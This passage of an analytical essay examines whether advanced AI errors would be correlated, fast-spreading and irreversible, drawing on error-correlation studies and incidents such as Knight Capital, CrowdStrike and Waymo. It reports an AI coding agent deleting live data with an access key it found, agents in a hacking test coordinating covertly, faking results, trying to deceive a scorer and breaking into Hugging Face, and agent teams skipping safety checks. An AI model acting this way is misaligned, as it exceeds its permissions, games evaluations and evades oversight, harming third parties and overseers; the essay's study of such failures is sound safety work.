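which is 0 in the first column and (0.055 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09 = 0.5 in the second. The other quantity is how often the models give the same wrong answer once both have failed. That happens about 33 per cent of the time in the first column, by chance alone, and 80 per cent of the time in the second.

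*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another. The models agreed substantially. Some of this is easy to explain, since two related Llama models from Meta agreed on 97 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87 per cent. Both were wrong on about 22 per cent of all the questions, so their agreement covered many questions.

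The same study found that the errors of more accurate models were more alike. This is the most direct evidence that mistakes become more alike as AI improves, but faults in the tests might explain part of it. Suppose the official answer is wrong for 2 per cent of questions, and good models answer those questions correctly. Such questions would make up a twentieth of the apparent errors of a model that gets 40 per cent of the test wrong, but half those of a model that gets 4 per cent wrong. Two excellent models would then seem to share many mistakes on questions they had both answered correctly. Researchers could find out how much this matters by checking the questions on which the best models agree with one another but not with the official answer.

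Newer models still share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Weaker models made the vote less accurate, but they would have had much less effect if their errors had been unrelated. A majority vote of 15 independent models, each right only 75 per cent of the time, would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

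At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a person who didn't know Colombian law couldn't tell which model to believe. This is a problem for people who hope to keep pace with AI by using one system to check another. They may do better to check an answer against something other than a second model, such as the text of the law.

None of these studies compares models with people, so it remains unknown whether AI errors are more alike than human ones.

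### Would the mistakes be few but large?

The best support for the view that a superintelligence would make few but large mistakes is that models are giving fewer wrong answers and tend to share the errors that remain. In the earlier example of a million decisions, shared errors made an AI more harmful than people even though its error rate was a tenth of theirs.

The hot mess results may count against this view less than they seem to. Erratic errors don't affect every copy at once, but a superintelligence with plenty of computing power could reduce them by considering each decision many times before acting. Suppose its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 3, so that 75 per cent of its error is erratic. Averaging 100 independent attempts reduces the variance to 0.03 and the total error from 4 to 1.03. About 97 per cent of the remaining error is bias, which every copy shares, so the mistakes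 become smaller on average but more alike.

Averaging helps less in a long series of actions, because each action changes the situation and some can't be undone. An AI could still deliberate before each step, but if it controls a power grid it may have only seconds. So erratic errors are likely to persist longest in work that must be done quickly.

The large differences in hallucination rates are better evidence against the view. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon face the same 100 questions, which neither can answer correctly, and behave as they did in Artificial Analysis' test. Astra would give about 59 wrong answers and Argon about 4, so they could give the same wrong answer to at most about 4 questions. Argon would decline to answer most of the others, which would warn anybody who had asked both models. Developers can evidently train models to fail differently, or at least to decline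 to answer more often. But nobody would get this warning from a second model if everybody used the same one.

Sohl-Dickstein defends drawing conclusions about superintelligence from present models. He trusts trends in how AI errors decrease with model size more than thought experiments, because such trends have often continued from toy systems to very capable ones. This is reasonable where the trend is clear, as it is for the number of wrong answers to factual questions. The trend in erratic errors is much less clear, since its direction depends on how hard the question is. The largest Qwen3 model in the study is also small by the standards of late 2026.

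This evidence is also limited because nearly all of it comes from questions whose answers people already know. A superintelligence designing something nobody has built would have many more ways to be wrong than a system choosing among four options, so two superintelligences might be less likely to make exactly the same mistake. But if both learned from the same human records, both could overlook a reaction that nobody had measured.

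## How far a machine's mistake spreads and whether it can be undone

If two superintelligences overlook the same reaction, the harm depends on how much they build before anybody notices, and on whether anybody can reverse it. A rough estimate of how many cases an error affects is

reach = r · T, up to a maximum of N

where r is the number of cases the system handles per hour, T is the number of hours before somebody stops it, and N is the number of cases there are. Suppose a clerk who has misread a rule handles ten benefit claims an hour, and a colleague notices after a 40-hour week. The clerk has got 400 claims wrong. Software that handles 10,000 claims an hour gets 400 wrong in under two and a half minutes, so its owners would have to notice the error 1,000 times as quickly to do no more damage than the clerk. They could also keep N small at first, for instance by trying the software on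 one town's claims.

### Why small faults become disasters

The best-known account of such disasters is the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which argues that the most dangerous systems are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, several minor failures can combine in ways nobody planned for or can understand at the time. In a tightly coupled one, each step triggers the next with little delay or slack, so a failure spreads before people can work out what is happening. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if one department loses its exam papers, the others carry on teaching.

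At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

Perrow called such accidents normal because he thought these systems were bound to have them eventually, however careful the staff. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add complexity. Complexity and tight coupling also need opposite remedies. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate, while tightly coupled ones need fast responses planned in advance. A superintelligence might escape this conflict, because it could investigate a strange reading and still respond within a second, but its overseers would have no time to check the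 response.

Critics of Perrow's theory, such as the political scientist Todd La Porte, pointed to aircraft carriers and air-traffic control, which have good safety records even though they are complex and tightly coupled. The theory is also hard to test, since it is easy to call a system too complex once it has failed. Complexity and tight coupling are still worth looking for when an automated system goes wrong.

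### Four automated failures

The first two failures in the table involved no AI, so they show only how errors spread through automated systems.

| Failure | AI? | Time | Reach | Cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No | 45 minutes | 4 million trades in 154 stocks | Over $460 million | Knight bore the loss and merged with another firm within a year |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | No | 78 minutes | Over 8 million devices | Disrupted flights, cancelled hospital appointments | About 99% back online after ten days |
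| Waymo, 2025 | Yes | Hours | 1,593 stoppages among about 800 taxis | Delays to an ambulance and fire crews | At least 63 retrievals by hand, then an update for every car |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Yes | 9 seconds | One company's live data and its customers' bookings | Over 30 hours of disruption | The host company recovered all the data |

A technician at Knight Capital, an American share-trading company, installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the company by the SEC, the US market regulator. That server still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched that function on. The old function no longer tracked whether its orders had been filled, so it kept trading.

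Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but nothing stopped the trading at that point. The company built up positions of about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. At a steady rate, it would have passed the limit in less than a second. Staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those as well.

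CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that a bug in the company's checking program let a faulty update through, and computers that loaded it crashed. The update was separate from the product's AI features. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own computers, but not small updates like this one. Earlier updates of the same type had worked, which made the company more confident in this one.

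Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update crashed more than eight million devices. Television stations went offline and hospitals had to cancel appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 per cent of those devices first and waited for the result, about 80,000 would have crashed.

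The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to download the fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. At 15 minutes each, eight million repairs would take two million hours. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

The third case involved cars driven by AI. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis handle a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis passed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and some taxis held up traffic.

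Such a backlog can form suddenly. Suppose the staff can answer 50 requests a minute. If 40 arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If 60 arrive each minute, 600 are unanswered after an hour, and the next car waits 12 minutes. Each request is sensible on its own, but the street jams because all the cars have the same reason to ask at the same time. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some taxis also blocked others, so clearing a street could mean moving them in the right order.

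According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one at the substation. The SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but this seems to be a count of stoppages, since The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages and just over 800 taxis in the affected area. Waymo told the state regulator that some stoppages had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, and San Francisco acknowledged that its records couldn't show the full effect on emergency services.

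The known harm was modest, though Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen taxis could be dangerous in an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo's taxis have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but crash rates don't include the harm from delaying an ambulance.

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using an AI coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to work on a test copy of the system. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent hit a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to send the command. The volume held the company's live data and its backups. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

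When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. If this account is right, the data loss was a mistake in the strict sense, although the agent had also broken a rule against running destructive commands unasked.

The host company, Railway, later recovered everything. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command did not. Railway now gives programs the same 48 hours. Other victims may not get their data back. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season and months of work.

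### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents, which were each supposed to work alone. Each agent had to use one particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. For an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, the flaw didn't allow this, so an agent assigned one of them couldn't succeed honestly.

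METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. One agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for others by creating folders in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed an automated scorer would read their records and fail anyone who hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

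The agents were trying to deceive a scorer that didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

The attack was therefore both a mistake and the pursuit of a wrong aim. If the agents had known that nobody would check their methods, they would have had little reason to break into Hugging Face, but they would still have cheated. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and they joined it anyway. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the intended flaw, so LeCun's claim that they did exactly what they were asked to do doesn't fit this evidence. Correcting their false belief would have spared Hugging Face, but it would also have helped them cheat, and OpenAI might not have noticed the cheating.

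It is unclear whether cleverer agents would have avoided the mistake. In the comments on a forum copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader said the agents had made up the scorer. Another replied that the public version of ExploitGym does penalise shortcuts, so the agents had made a reasonable guess about which version OpenAI was using, and the first reader agreed.

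Both the false belief and the hacking methods spread through the message board. After an agent showed how to read files on Hugging Face's servers, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, most within hours.

OpenAI had already tried to fix the underlying problem. Agents had been using a similar board in June, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the software store, which erased the messages. When it restarted the tests on 7 July, the agents still had the same reasons to send messages, and by the next day they were communicating again.

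Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, two days after they first got into its servers. By then many of the agents had already stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and the attack might have gone further if they had kept running.

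About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained results that agents had faked. All the fakes it found were small and obvious tests, but METR notes that highly successful tampering might not show up in the records. That would make recovery much harder, because people can't undo actions they don't know about. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

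The investigation had serious limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, studied only one week of events and had no access to the model behind about 95 per cent of the activity. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report.

### When each agent leaves the checking to another

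The agents at Hugging Face worked together to break the rules, but a team of agents can also do harm when each one sticks to its own job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight other agents.

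With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So more capable models were not consistently better or worse in teams.

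A program that misses more cases also costs less to run, so part of the gap could be due to the teams weighing the goals differently. But the teams were also less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix it if they saw that it was harming patients. Across all the models, the single agent's programs caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases than the teams' programs did. After Srinivasan and colleagues allowed for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points. These factors explained less of the difference in the news task.

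Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it can cancel the benefit of having more checkers. Suppose a lone agent tests the finished program 90 per cent of the time. If each of nine agents tests it with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − q)⁹

If each agent in the team has a 23 per cent chance of testing the program, the team is as reliable as the lone agent. If that chance is 5 per cent, nobody tests the program 63 per cent of the time. Copies of one model could do worse, because they are likely to reach the same conclusion about whose job it is.

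Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably close the gap. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Hospitals and building sites already work much the same way. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and a safety lead that shares the team's false belief won't correct it.

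### Human disasters, fast and slow

Human errors can spread quickly too. On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, began leaking toxic gas, which killed thousands of people. The gas would have spread just as fast if a machine had been running the plant.

Other human errors spread slowly enough for people to limit the damage. A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and pregnant women took it for nausea. The company withdrew it in 1961, after doctors linked it to birth defects, but by then it had harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States escaped most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence that the drug was safe and never approved it.

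In Perrow's terms, the countries' decisions were loosely coupled, so one regulator could refuse a drug that others had allowed. If every regulator relied on copies of the same AI, a wrong approval could take effect everywhere on the same day.

A slow error gives people more time to respond only if they notice it. People took years to discover thalidomide's effects, while CrowdStrike's customers noticed a problem within minutes. Manufacturers had been selling chlorofluorocarbons, used in fridges and spray cans, for over 40 years when chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, and scientists expect most of the layer to recover around the middle of this century, well over a hundred years after the first sales.

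### Which errors can people reverse?

The speed and copying that spread a machine's errors also help people correct them. After the power cut, for example, Waymo began giving its whole fleet better information about outages, without having to retrain 800 drivers one by one. This advantage over humans should grow as AI gets better at finding and repairing faults.

The advantage shrinks once an error affects anything outside the software. Knight could switch off its servers, but it couldn't cancel most of the trades, because other people now owned the shares. Correcting a program can't revive a patient killed by the wrong dose or restore a burnt-out transmission line.

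Switching off a superintelligence wouldn't stop a microbe it had already released, because living things can keep multiplying on their own. In 1935 Australian scientists brought about 100 cane toads to Queensland to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads didn't control the beetles, and Australia is now thought to have more than 200 million toads. If an organism's numbers double every week, people who wait ten weeks to remove it will face about 1,000 times as many, and those who wait 20 weeks will face about a million times as many.

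Military errors provoke a response. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, and admitting the mistake won't bring back the one the other side has fired in return. If both sides used automated systems that reacted within seconds, somebody like Petrov would have no time to wait for more evidence.

One remedy is to delay only the actions that people can't reverse. Suppose an AI takes 10,000 actions a day and ten of them are irreversible. If the system delays those ten for 48 hours, the other 99.9 per cent go ahead at full speed and staff have only ten actions a day to review.

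It is hard to know which ten to delay. The PocketOS agent apparently predicted that its deletion would affect only a test copy, so an instruction to pause before deleting live data might not have stopped it. Railway's 48-hour delay is better because it applies whatever the agent predicts. But the delay works because everybody knows what deleting a volume does. Nobody could write a complete list of the chemical or biological actions that will turn out to be irreversible, and a delay is useful only if somebody can spot the error before the delay ends.

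### What past incidents can't show

In all these incidents, people could work out what had gone wrong and repair it. Nobody has yet seen how a system far more capable than its overseers would fail. Its error might lie in reasoning they couldn't follow, or the early results might look like success. They might also need AI to tell them what had happened. METR's investigators needed that help after one week of activity by agents whose reasoning people could still mostly read.

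The record is also biased because it contains only failures that people noticed and survived. If some AI failures are unrecoverable but none of those has happened yet, the record would look the same as if all AI failures were recoverable.

Ajeya Cotra, another of the Hugging Face investigators, gives a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". More capable systems could produce fewer warnings because they make fewer errors or because they are better at hiding what they do, and people couldn't tell which from a few years without warnings.
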